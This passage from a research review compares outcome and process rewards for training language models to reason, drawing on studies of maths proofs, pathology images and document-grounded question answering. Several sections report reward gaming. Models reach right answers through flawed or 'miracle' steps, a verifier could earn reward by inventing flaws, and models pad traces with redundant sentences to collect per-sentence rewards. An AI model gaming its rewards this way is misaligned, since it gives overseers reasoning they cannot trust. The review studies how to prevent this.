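Part of this follows from how the labels work. When an ORM scores the correct first line of pen trace B, it has no information about the mistake in the next line, so it will probably score the first line as correct, which matches the human label and not the answer label. But the same pattern appeared when the researchers looked only at last lines, where the two labels differ only if flawed working led to a right answer.

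The proposed explanation is that recognizing a bad step is easier than solving the problem. To approve trace A because it ends on 90, the ORM would have to determine that 90 is right. It can more easily learn that 12 × 8 is not 98, and this predicts the answer labels well because false lines mostly occur in solutions with wrong answers. Selecting solutions with the ORM also cut the imitation model's trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%. Trace error is measured only on solutions with right answers, so finding more right answers can't by itself explain the drop.

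The shortcut depends on flawed working usually leading to a wrong answer. If it often led to the right one, an ORM would be less likely to penalise it. Uesato and colleagues warn that their finding may not carry over to other domains.

They also tested something closer to verifiability by letting the system decline to answer when the reward model scored its solution low. Declining 30% of the questions cut the imitation model's wrong answers by a factor of five, from 14.1% to 2.7% with PRM selection. The same rule cut them by a factor of only three for the few-shot model with answer rewards. They suggest that a reward model can estimate its confidence better when the steps are more often right, but say this needs further study.

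### Choosing among many solutions

OpenAI ran the next large experiment in 2023, with results more favourable to step labels. Lightman and colleagues used models based on GPT-4 and the MATH dataset, whose problems are much harder than those in GSM8K. They had one fixed model write up to 1,860 solutions per problem, and each reward model selected the solution it scored highest. The PRM's selections had the right answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems. The ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the PRM's lead grew as the number of solutions increased.

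The result also held on 234 questions from recent American school examinations and mathematics competitions, which the models couldn't have seen in training. With 100 solutions per question, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%.

The ORM's training set was about ten times larger than the PRM's, which contained solutions the researchers had picked because they were hard to judge. For a fairer test, they trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human annotators. Models trained on its step labels selected more correct answers than models trained only on a verdict on the whole solution, whether that verdict came from the PRM or from an answer key. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie would attribute such a gap to the algorithms. Lightman and colleagues think step labels help because the model doesn't have to work out where a failed solution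 went wrong. They explain the difference between their result and DeepMind's by the amount of data, since in their own curves a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision.

This is strong evidence that step labels make a reward model better at finding right answers. In OpenAI's graph, any selected solution that reaches the right final answer counts as a success, including one like trace A, so the graph doesn't measure verifiability separately. The researchers didn't report the trace error of the selected solutions or measure how interpretable they were.

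To get the most from the annotators labelling the PRM800K dataset, the researchers mainly showed them solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that had a wrong answer. Only 14% of the labelled solutions reached the correct answer, so the dataset mostly covers mistakes that an answer key would have caught. It has fewer examples of the mistakes that trace error measures, those in solutions with correct answers.

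The labelling rules required an acceptable step to be correct and to contain only computations "that can be verified easily", so a correct line that skipped a long calculation was supposed to get a negative label. The labels reward legibility as well as correctness, and a model trained on them might well learn to write in smaller steps. This is the best reason in the paper to expect more checkable reasoning. Giving people the selected solutions to check would have been an easy way to test it.

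### Whether answer rewards also improve the steps

By 2025 most developers of open reasoning models were training with answer rewards, so researchers began studying how those rewards affect the models' reasoning steps. Other work had found that a base model without this training catches up with its trained version if both get enough attempts at each problem. One interpretation is that training with answer rewards only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach.

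Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that the base model catches up partly by reaching right answers through bad reasoning. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K attempts has the right answer. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, requires the answer and the reasoning to be right in the same attempt. If a model writes G responses, c of them with right answers and d with right answers and right reasoning, the two measures are:

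Pass@K = 1 − (ways to choose K of the G − c wrong responses) / (ways to choose K of all G)

CoT-Pass@K = the same formula with d in place of c

Two of the three pen traces, A and C, reach the right answer, so c = 2. Trace A's reasoning contains errors, so only trace C counts toward d, and d = 1. Every pair of traces contains a right answer, so Pass@2 is 1. Only two of the three pairs contain trace C, so CoT-Pass@2 is 0.67. Trace C's reasoning counts as right because the measure covers only the text.

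Wen and colleagues also prove that answer rewards favour sound reasoning on average, under one main assumption. Let p be the share of responses with sound reasoning, α the chance that a sound response has the right answer, and β the same chance for an unsound one. The assumption is that α is greater than β. With large groups of responses, the expected GRPO advantages are then:

sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

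unsound reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose that p is 0.4, α is 0.9 and β is 0.3. The average reward is 0.54 and σ is about 0.50, so sound responses get +0.72 on average and unsound ones get −0.48. But an unsound response that reaches the right answer gets +0.92, the same as a sound response that does. Answer rewards discourage unsound reasoning only because it reaches the right answer less often. If a shortcut works nearly every time, β is close to α and the difference between the two averages nearly disappears. Wen and colleagues accept that the assumption can fail, and that training may then reinforce wrong reasoning.

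The experiments compare a 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba's Qwen series with a version trained on answer rewards. On the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the trained model kept a clear lead in CoT-Pass@K up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The effect was less apparent on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

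The researchers also repeated the training and tracked the share of right-answer responses with sound reasoning, essentially the reverse of trace error, which rose steadily from the start. After 180 training steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but many of its right-answer responses to them still contained flawed reasoning. This fits how GRPO works, since a group in which every answer is right gives no training signal.

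An eight-billion-parameter language model judged all this reasoning. The researchers had it check each trace several times and inspected some of the hardest cases themselves. The judge's mistakes matter more when a model makes many attempts. If the judge wrongly approved 5% of flawed solutions, a model that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning 20 times on a problem would have a 64% chance of getting credit for at least one of those solutions. Such mistakes would probably help the base model more than the trained one, so they don't easily explain the trained model's lead, which also held when every check had to approve the trace.

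The study therefore supports the claim that answer rewards can improve step correctness. It included no model trained with step rewards, so it can't show whether they would have worked better. Its evidence also covers only the written steps. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training with answer rewards changes a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. Both findings can be true, because a model may write better solutions without representing mistakes any differently.

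### Miracle steps and rubric rewards

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a less reassuring picture of answer rewards in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. Four annotators then sorted the flaws in its correctly answered solutions into six types. Some solutions reached the right number by luck, as when a pupil simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. Others inferred a rule from a few cases or divided by a quantity that might have been zero.

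The title refers to one type, the miracle step, which is a sudden jump to the correct result without a valid derivation. In one solution, the model has to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. It tries two pairs that fail, writes down the correct pair without deriving it, checks that pair for n = 1, and declares it the only solution.

To see where such answers come from, the researchers made the model answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other flaws. The researchers suspect that the model had memorised some answers from its training data, though they call the link correlational. A reader who tried to trace a miracle step would find that the text leaves out the reasoning, so there would be nothing to correct.

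Their remedy is a reward model that reads the whole solution and scores it from 0 to 10 against a rubric written for that problem. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics. This rewards the process, but it isn't a step-level reward, because the solution gets one score. Mang and colleagues replaced the answer reward with this score and kept the rest of the training the same. They then measured how many problems from AIME 2024 the model could solve soundly at least once in 1,024 attempts:

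| Training reward | Right answer at least once | Right answer with sound reasoning at least once | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 57.9% | 26.7% | 31.2 points |
| Rubric score | 83.9% | 62.6% | 21.3 points |

Accuracy improved, and soundness improved more. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and unchecked preconditions, such as a possible division by zero, fell from 232 to 113. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. The researchers attribute the increase to longer solutions, which have more places for errors to occur.

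Gemini also judged which solutions were sound. Human checks found that its judgments matched those of experts well and didn't favour the rubric-trained model. But the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the benefit of rubrics from that of learning from a stronger model. Of the solutions to which the reward gave a perfect score of 10, 17.6% were still flawed. Success once in 1,024 attempts shows what a model can do at its best, but a user usually reads only one solution.

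Better answers don't always come with better steps under step-level rewards either. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a model with only half a billion parameters on GSM8K. Their process reward was the share of steps whose calculations matched the reference solution. The model answered 63.7% of questions correctly after training with this reward, against 53.8% with an answer reward. But in a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of the traces were logically valid with the process reward, against 40% with the answer reward. The abstract reports higher step validity for the process reward, but the paper's own table contradicts this.

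The model trained with process rewards wrote long solutions that repeated steps and contradicted themselves, despite a penalty for excess length. A model trained with 90% process reward and 10% answer reward did much better, with 61.1% right answers and 60% valid traces. The difference between 22% and 40% is only eight solutions, so the evidence is weak, but the first model was plausibly rewarded for individual lines without producing a sound argument.

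### Rewarding whole proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) give two reasons in *DeepSeekMath-V2* why DeepSeek trained a model to grade proofs. A proof often has no final answer to check, and models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and would approve proofs with obvious flaws.

Mathematicians graded a set of model-written proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The researchers trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and predict its grade. But the verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right grade and inventing the problems, so they trained another model, the meta-verifier, to check that the listed problems exist and justify the grade. After they added its feedback to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by the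 meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate as before.

The verifier then supplied the reward for a proof-writing model, which also had to assess its own proof:

reward = 0.76 × grade of the proof + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

The self-assessment loses points if its grade differs from the verifier's or if its list of problems is unsound. A model can therefore earn 0.24 for a worthless proof if it admits the proof is worthless, but it earns 0 if it calls the proof perfect. For a proof with a minor gap, the model can earn 0.62 if it assesses the proof honestly and at most 0.50 if it overstates the proof's quality.

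The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Experts graded the proofs. The model had a lot of computing time for each problem, with a pool of 64 candidate proofs, 64 analyses of each proof and up to 16 rounds of revision.

DeepSeek's method rewards whole proofs, so its success isn't direct evidence for step-level rewards. The researchers also didn't train a comparable model without the verifier, which would have shown how much the proof grades contributed. But the verifier and meta-verifier directly address locating errors, which most training experiments leave out. Shao and colleagues report that when the model failed to solve a problem, it typically identified the real flaws in its own proof. This is close to what supporters of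 traceability want, but the paper doesn't report how often it happened.

### Right answers and valid proofs

Models differ a lot in how often they give a right answer with an invalid proof, and final-answer scores alone don't show this. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges with experience of olympiads or national selection grade 5,062 proofs by six models. For one group of problems, they kept only proofs with the right final answer, so the grades show how often those proofs were invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its accuracy when the proof also had to be correct, and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%.

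These judges were also more consistent than the raters in the DeepMind study. They agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that two of them graded. Chance could explain much less of this agreement than in the DeepMind study, because 43% of the whole collection was correct. If the double-graded proofs had the same mix, kappa would be about 0.8. Dekoninck and colleagues had refined their grading rules in a pilot phase, and the judges could read a list of possible problems compiled by another model. With this help, experts can judge hard proofs fairly reliably.

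Other recent studies disagree about how often correct answers come with flawed reasoning. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which tests short answers and proofs separately at olympiad level, reports that for most models a correct short answer doesn't necessarily mean correct reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found very few mismatches between answers and reasoning on MATH-500, which it attributes to the problems having so many possible answers that bad reasoning rarely reaches the right one. When the same study asked models which of two responses was better, they often chose correctly but gave flawed reasons, as expected when a random guess is right half the time.

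The gap between right answers and right reasoning may also be closing. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites earlier work that found a gap of about 16 percentage points, and a report that the gap grew with model size. In its own tests, however, the largest and best models had the smallest gaps. If that holds more widely, errors in reasoning traces will become a smaller problem as models improve, whichever reward their developers use.

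A correct proof can still be hard to follow. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) compares models by scoring the quality of the writing and argument in their correct, fully justified solutions to 382 competition problems. Most of its quality measures were only weakly related to accuracy. One large Qwen model scored better on quality than its low accuracy would suggest, while GLM-5 was fairly accurate but scored poorly on most of the measures.

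## Training experiments where steps can be checked against documents or measurements

When a model answers questions about a news article or a medical image, its reasoning steps contain claims that a checker can compare with the source. Four studies from 2026 used such comparisons as process rewards. In all four, adding the process reward to an answer reward produced better answers than the answer reward alone. The evidence about the steps themselves is more mixed, partly because each study used its own definition of a good step.

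### Quantities with a measured truth

Pathologists examine tumour tissue partly to see how the immune system is responding. For instance, they count CD8-positive T cells, which can kill tumour cells, and note whether these cells have entered the tumour. This takes two kinds of image. An ordinary stained section shows the tissue's structure, including the border between the epithelium, which contains the tumour cells in these cancers, and the supporting tissue, or stroma. Multiplex immunofluorescence makes chosen proteins glow, so pathologists can see which cells are CD8-positive.

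In *Beyond Final Answers*, Duan, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model called HERMES to read two images of the same piece of tissue. The questions concern a square field 112 micrometres wide. Some ask for the density of CD8-positive cells in the epithelium or stroma, and others ask where these cells have entered the epithelium. The rest ask what share of epithelial nuclei carry Ki67, a protein found in dividing cells, or whether the cells that carry it are mainly epithelial.

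HERMES's reasoning follows a fixed template based on clinical scoring guidelines. Each step identifies the image used and gives a quantity. In one test field, the output listed 29% stromal coverage and 12 CD8-positive cells in the stroma, which gave a density of 3,307 cells per square millimetre. The true density was 3,322.

Software had already identified the cells and their proteins, and it outlined the epithelium with a marker that the model is never given, so no one had to label these steps by hand. These measurements depend on thresholds and image processing, so they can be wrong, but they don't depend on a language model's evaluation of the trace.

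The model first learned to imitate traces filled in with the true quantities. It then went through GRPO with this reward:

reward = format reward + answer reward + 0.5 × process reward

process reward = ¼ × the sum, over four quantities, of max(0, 1 − |stated − true| / tolerance)

A quantity that the model doesn't state scores 0. The tolerance is 30 percentage points for shares of the field, and for cell counts it shrinks during training. If the true count is 12, the tolerance is 12 cells in the first third of training, 6 in the second and 3.6 in the last, so a stated count of 9 earns 0.75, then 0.50, then 0.17. Steps are checked separately, but the algorithm adds all the scores into one number for the whole response and can't use it to identify which step was wrong.

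### Leaving the prescribed steps

Duan and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning without the process reward, with the same starting model, questions and settings. In their test, a cell count was correct if it was within one cell or 10% of the true value, and a share of the field was correct if it was within 10 percentage points. Missing quantities counted as wrong.

| Training | Right answers | Required quantities stated | Required quantities correct |
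|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 78.8% | 100% | 58.4% |
| Imitation, then answer reward | 80.0% | 83.7% | 37.2% |
| Imitation, then answer and process rewards | 84.5% | 100% | 66.2% |

Training with the answer reward alone improved the answers slightly but made the stated quantities much worse. Omissions explain only part of the decline, since just 44% of the quantities the model did state were correct.

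On the two kinds of Ki67 question, the model drifted, abandoning the prescribed steps in 96% to 99% of its responses. It counted all nuclei on the fluorescence image, although the guidelines call for counting epithelial nuclei on the ordinary stained image. When a question asked whether the Ki67-positive cells were mainly epithelial, the model gave the right number of epithelial nuclei 1.2% of the time, compared with 30% for HERMES. It still answered 92.4% of these questions correctly, compared with 94.4% for HERMES.

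The two results are compatible because the answer to that question depends only on whether more Ki67-positive nuclei lie inside or outside the epithelium. The total number of epithelial nuclei doesn't affect the answer, so the answer reward didn't penalize errors in that count. A pathologist who audited the trace would find that it didn't follow the guideline, but this would hardly be noticeable from the answers alone.

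The rise from 58.4% to 66.2% is unsurprising because the process reward and the test used the same four quantities. The fall to 37.2% is more informative because the answer reward never penalised a correct quantity. The difference in accuracy is less certain. Two more training runs of HERMES reached 83.4% and 82.7%, but Duan and colleagues report only one run without the process reward. That run also barely learned anything, since its average answer reward was 0.71 over the first 40 training steps and 0.70 over the last 40. A better-tuned run might have narrowed the gap.

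The answers are probably better partly because the process reward can still give a training signal when all eight responses to a question reach the right label.

HERMES still made many errors. It stated all four quantities correctly for only 236 of the 1,000 test questions, and it answered 90.7% of those 236 correctly. Roughly three-quarters of its right answers came with at least one wrong quantity, though the standard for answers was looser, since a density counted as right within a factor of two. But the traces are short, at about 190 tokens, and a pathologist who doubts a count of 12 cells can recount them. Duan and colleagues did not ask pathologists to try this.

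### Editing a stated quantity

Duan and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the stated quantities by changing a decisive one in the trace and letting HERMES continue. For example, they might triple the CD8-positive count or swap the Ki67-positive counts inside and outside the epithelium. In all 885 test questions, the answer changed as the edit implied, and without an edit the model always reproduced its original answer. HERMES therefore differs from the model behind pen trace C, which kept answering 90 regardless of what was in its working.

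However, the paper reports this test only for HERMES, not for the model trained without the process reward or the one that only imitated traces. The test therefore can't show that the process reward made the answers depend on the steps. Imitation alone may have done so, because every trace the model imitated ended with an answer calculated from the quantities in that trace. The test would have been especially useful on the model that drifted, which gave acceptable answers to 81.6% of the questions about the share of Ki67-positive nuclei but got only 22.8% of the required quantities right. That model may have calculated its answers from different quantities, or its answers may have depended little on its written steps.

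Editing the text doesn't show where the quantities came from, so the researchers also edited the images. When they removed three CD8-positive cells from the fluorescence image, HERMES's stated count fell in 89.7% of fields. As a control, they made the same change at places with no T cell nearby. HERMES kept the same count and answer in 73.3% of those fields, while two larger general-purpose models did so in 5.1% and 16.4%. HERMES's counts mostly depend on the cells in the image, but the irrelevant change still affected its count or answer in about a quarter of the control fields.

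A system doesn't need a readable trace to do well on these questions. Duan and colleagues also trained small predictors on the output of existing pathology models, without any written reasoning. These predictors reached 80.4% on the same test and beat HERMES on questions about the source of Ki67-positive cells (98.0% against 94.4%). Their average fell to 59.6% and 43.5% on two sets of patients from other studies, where HERMES scored 76.4% and 76.7%.

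### Right answers from unsupported steps

When a question is about documents, reasoning steps can be checked against the text. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) count a step as faithful if the supplied passages state or imply every claim in it. They collected about 160,000 traces from ten models on four datasets. Two datasets require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, and the other two contain logic questions from entrance and civil service examinations.

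To classify the errors, the researchers had a language model describe more than 30,000 faulty steps in its own words. An algorithm grouped the descriptions into 138 clusters, which they merged into eight categories. The first four categories in this table come from the examination questions and the others from the Wikipedia questions.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Reversed reasoning | A group must be united to have influence, but the step makes an inability to unite the requirement |
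| Wrong argument reading | The step treats Napoleon as a member of the alliance that fought him |
| Rule violation | The step sends Berto to Canada although the passage says he doesn't go there |
| Overreaching claim | "Almost all" advances in genetics become "every" advance |
| Groundedness violation | The step supposes that a film director died in Rome because a passage mentions an embassy there |
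| Contradiction | The passage says the French won at Borodino, and the step says the Russians did |
| Confusion | The step gives Finland the Dutch word for a type of college |
| Evidence neglect | The step says that a building date is missing when the passage states it |

The same eight categories emerged when a model from another developer wrote the descriptions, though people again did the final merging.

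Three language models then labelled every step. For the test set, the researchers chose 437 traces on which the models disagreed, and pairs of people labelled the 2,044 steps in them. The annotators' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.82, compared with 0.34 for DeepMind's raters on solutions with right answers. People may agree more easily when checking a sentence against a passage than when looking for a subtle flaw in primary-school maths. The annotators had also been trained in a detailed list of errors.

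Of the test traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. The test set contains unusually hard cases, so this figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. It also counts as unfaithful some steps that many readers wouldn't mind. In one trace, the model had to name the main airport of the city where a footballer's team is based. The passages don't say where the team is based, so the model used its own knowledge that Bromma is a district of Stockholm, which is true but not supported by the passages. In another trace, the model accepted an argument that a man had committed fraud by selling a defective bicycle, then noticed in the next step that he hadn't known about the defect. The first step counts as unfaithful even though the model corrected it.

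*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found a larger mismatch in small reasoning models. The researchers tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 on questions about news articles. A language model judged 67.4% of its answers faithful to the article, but only 6.0% of its traces were free of unfaithful sentences. Many of those sentences hardly affected the answer. When the researchers kept only the sentences whose removal made the answer or a later key sentence much less predictable, 39.1% of the traces were free of errors.

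They also tested whether an error behind a right answer can lead to errors on other questions. They gave GPT-5.2 a set of traces with right answers but some unfaithful sentences, and had it write new questions about the same articles that would exploit those mistakes. The small model gave unfaithful answers to 59.5% of the new questions, and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters did so for 48.8%. These rates are probably inflated, because the researchers told GPT-5.2 to add distractors and kept the hardest of five questions for each trace. Flawed steps behind right answers still matter in practice, because the same misreading can lead to a wrong answer when the question changes.

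### How well models detect unsupported steps

A process reward based on documents needs a way to recognise unfaithful steps. Pham and colleagues measured how well models do this using F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. They also scored whether a model could name the category of error.

| Model | Finding unfaithful steps | Naming the error |
|---|---|---|
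| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 | 58.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 77.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 49.6 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on GRACE | 71.2 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained on GRACE | 68.6 | 64.8 |

Small models learned to detect errors from a few thousand labelled traces but remained well behind the best large model. Without the list of error categories, Gemma's score for finding errors fell from 77.5 to 68.8. All these scores would probably be higher on ordinary traces, which give judges less to disagree about.

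Naming the error matters for repairing it. If a step ignores evidence in the passage, the reader should reread the passage, whereas an overreaching claim may only need "every" changed to "almost all". Most models were much worse at naming the error than at noticing that something was wrong.

### What answer rewards do to faithfulness

Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on the four source datasets. They rewarded one version of each model for the word overlap between its answer and the reference answer. Another version also received a process reward, equal to the share of its steps that a PRM approved. The PRM was a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on GRACE traces labelled by language models. Two larger models then judged the faithfulness of the steps.

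| Size | Reward | Examination score | Wikipedia score | Faithfulness, Qwen judge | Faithfulness, Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | None | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| 1.7B | Answer | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| 1.7B | Answer and PRM | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| 4B | None | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| 4B | Answer | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
| 4B | Answer and PRM | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
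| 8B | None | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| 8B | Answer | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| 8B | Answer and PRM | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

In the smallest model, the answer reward more than doubled the Wikipedia score but lowered faithfulness. The eight-billion-parameter model showed a milder trade-off, while in the four-billion-parameter model the answer reward slightly improved faithfulness. Adding the PRM raised every score at every size. It raised faithfulness by about ten points in the smallest model, one point or less in the four-billion-parameter model, and two to three points in the eight-billion-parameter model.

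The faithfulness scores aren't independent of the training. The Qwen judge was one of the three models that labelled the PRM's training data, and the Gemma judge belongs to the same family as another. If those models made the same error, such as accepting true but unsupported facts, the PRM would learn it, the trained model could exploit it and the judges would miss it. The gains therefore show that the trained models wrote steps more acceptable to this group of models. Some of the improvement is probably real, because the same group's labels also helped small models agree with human annotators on the test set.

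Nie and colleagues saw a similar conflict. When they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on answers alone, its traces became less faithful to the documents even as its answers became more faithful. The effect on the traces may not be typical, because the model's average answer accuracy fell from 44.9% to 38.7% even though the training rewarded correct answers.

Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found that answer rewards increased the share of sound reasoning in mathematics. They assumed that sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often. That assumption can fail when a model has already learned the answer elsewhere, as with the Stockholm airport, or when a prescribed step doesn't affect the answer, as with the count of epithelial nuclei.

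### Supported steps that add nothing

If a model is rewarded for the share of its steps that are faithful, it can raise its reward by restating the passage, without reasoning any better. A model with three faithful steps out of four earns 0.75. If it adds four restatements, each of which counts as a faithful step, seven of its eight steps are faithful and it earns 0.875.

Nie and colleagues' method, FaithRL, scores each sentence of a trace with HHEM-2.1, an existing detector of unsupported claims. If the final answer is right, each sentence receives +1 if the document supports it and −1 if not. If the answer is wrong, the whole trace receives −1. The models learned to write correct sentences that added no information, because each one earned a reward.

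The remedy was an "information gain penalty". For each sentence, a program finds the most similar earlier sentence in the trace. If the similarity is above 0.9, the program treats the new sentence as redundant and reduces its reward:

reward for a redundant but faithful sentence = max(0, 1 − 0.2 × L)

L is the number of times the trace has returned to the same earlier sentence. The first repeat earns 0.8, the second 0.6 and the fifth nothing. A further penalty applies to repeated sequences of words.

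This discourages repetition, but it doesn't measure whether a sentence helps to answer the question. A model could copy a series of different irrelevant facts from the article and receive the full reward for each. Training can also reinforce an occasional repeat. The algorithm compares each token's reward with the average for all responses to the question, so if that average is 0.5, a first repeat with a reward of 0.8 still becomes more probable.

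FaithRL also compares different continuations of the same text. When the detector finds an unfaithful sentence, the training software cuts the trace just before it and has the model continue from there. If the original response earns −1 and the new one +1, the shared beginning receives 0 on average, while training discourages the old continuation and encourages the new one. This comes closer to measuring the advantage of a step than comparing unrelated responses would.

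The researchers removed each part in turn and tested the 1.5-billion-parameter model on five datasets:

| Version | Answer accuracy | Answers judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 44.9 | 66.2 |
| Answer reward only | 38.7 | 77.3 |
| Full FaithRL | 62.3 | 79.8 |
| Without the information gain penalty | 61.1 | 77.9 |
| Without the repetition penalty | 54.7 | 74.1 |
| Without the new continuations | 54.3 | 67.2 |

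The information gain penalty had a modest effect, and the new continuations mattered far more. Without the continuations, the sentence rewards still improved accuracy, but the model's answers were hardly more faithful than before training. Much of FaithRL's success therefore seems to come from how it samples responses rather than from the sentence rewards.

With FaithRL, the share of unfaithful sentences in the reasoning traces fell from 21.0% to 7.5% when the model answered a news question correctly, and from 40.6% to 13.9% when it answered incorrectly. The judge, Qwen3-32B, had not supplied the rewards, so this result is less circular than the faithfulness scores in *GRACE*. The 1.7-billion-parameter model also generated about an eighth as many tokens with FaithRL as with an answer reward, which leaves a reader much less to check, provided the missing text wasn't needed.

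### Rewarding a clinical method

Doctors who practise evidence-based medicine are supposed to ask a clear question, acquire evidence, appraise it, apply it to the patient and assess the decision. *FaithMed* turns these stages into a checklist for models that search medical texts before answering. Clinicians helped to design 26 items. A program then used a language model to merge overlapping items and rewrite those that rarely applied. The program also removed items that traces almost always or almost never satisfied. This left 15 items, which a medical expert reviewed.

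A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, checks each step against the items for its stage. It judges a search on whether the search looks for relevant evidence, for instance, and a final answer on whether the model reviewed its decision. The algorithm compares each step's score with the scores of other steps taken in similar circumstances:

advantage of a step = advantage of the final answer + 0.05 × advantage of the step's checklist score

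One published example concerns a 12-year-old with leprosy and four numb patches of skin. An untrained model chose the three-drug treatment for adults with many lesions, even though its trace included the patient's age and number of lesions. The trained model chose two drugs, and its trace included the rule that the three-drug category starts at six lesions. A reader can find and correct the untrained model's error from its trace, which contains the facts that conflict with its choice. The researchers selected the example to illustrate good and bad application of evidence, so it doesn't show how common either is.

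On seven medical benchmarks, a 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.0% accuracy with an answer reward alone and 47.8% with step scores added. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 56.5% and 61.2%. (The average gain is 5.8 points, as the abstract states, although the introduction gives 10.8.) When the researchers instead gave the whole response one checklist score, accuracy was only 41.5% and 56.8%. They explain that an early search then receives credit or blame for how the model handled evidence later. HERMES and the models in *GRACE* improved with a single pooled score, so pooling isn't always a serious problem, but their traces didn't involve repeated searches.

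The benefit shrank when the models had first been trained to imitate traces from DeepSeek-R1. Step scores then raised the smaller model's accuracy by 1.1 points and the larger model's by 2.1, compared with an answer reward. Uesato and colleagues similarly found that the choice of reward made little difference to trace error once the models had been trained to imitate human solutions.

Checklist scores rose too. For the larger model, the score for applying evidence rose from 23.3 to 41.4 and the score for assessing the decision from 9.0 to 19.1, so most items in both stages remained unmet. The published checklist scores don't include a model trained on answers alone, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from the step rewards. The accuracy results do include that comparison. The clearest evidence that the reward changed the steps comes from an experiment that left out one stage of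 the checklist at a time. Leaving out a stage lowered that stage's score by eight to nine points in four cases and by about three points for asking a clear question. Most other scores fell by less.

### How far the source of step truth matters

The four studies differ in what decided whether a step was good and in how independently they tested the result.

| Study | What judged steps in training | How the reward reached the text | What judged steps afterwards | Gain in answer score over an answer reward |
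|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Cell measurements | One number per response | The same measurements | 4.5 points |
| Pham and colleagues | A PRM trained on model-written labels | One number per response | Two models, one of which had helped to write the labels | 0.4 to 3.3 points |
| Nie and colleagues | An existing detector | A score for each sentence | A different model | 1.4 to 23.6 points |
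| *FaithMed* | A model with a clinical checklist | A score for each step | The same checklist | 4.7 to 6.8 points |

The gains in the last column aren't directly comparable, because the tasks and scores differ and the 23.6 points come from the answer-reward run that went badly. The gains also don't consistently track how reliably each study could check its steps. HERMES had the most objective reward and by far the largest gain in correct steps over an answer reward, 29 points, but it also had the simplest task, with four known quantities in a fixed template that the model had already learned. The small gains in the larger *GRACE* models might reflect a weak PRM, which was no bigger than one of the models it trained and half the size of the other. But those models were also more faithful to begin with and had less room to improve.

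Nie and colleagues ran a more direct test, changing only the judge. Training raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 69.3% to 73.7% when HHEM-2.1 scored the sentences, but lowered it to 67.4% when Qwen3-8B did. The share of faithful answers rose from 90.1% to 91.5% with HHEM-2.1 and fell to 83.4% with Qwen3-8B. HHEM-2.1 is itself far from perfect, with a precision of 86% and a recall of 83% against human labels on 200 traces.

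In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, rule-based step scores failed along with those from language models, so unreliable judges can't fully explain the failures. One possible reason is that a deduction can be valid without helping to solve the problem, just as a sentence in FaithRL could be faithful and add nothing. Another is that each kind of task needs its own reward, as the deductive reasoning paper's comparison of algebra with logic suggested. The four successful studies are consistent with this second explanation, since each used a reward designed for a particular kind of task.

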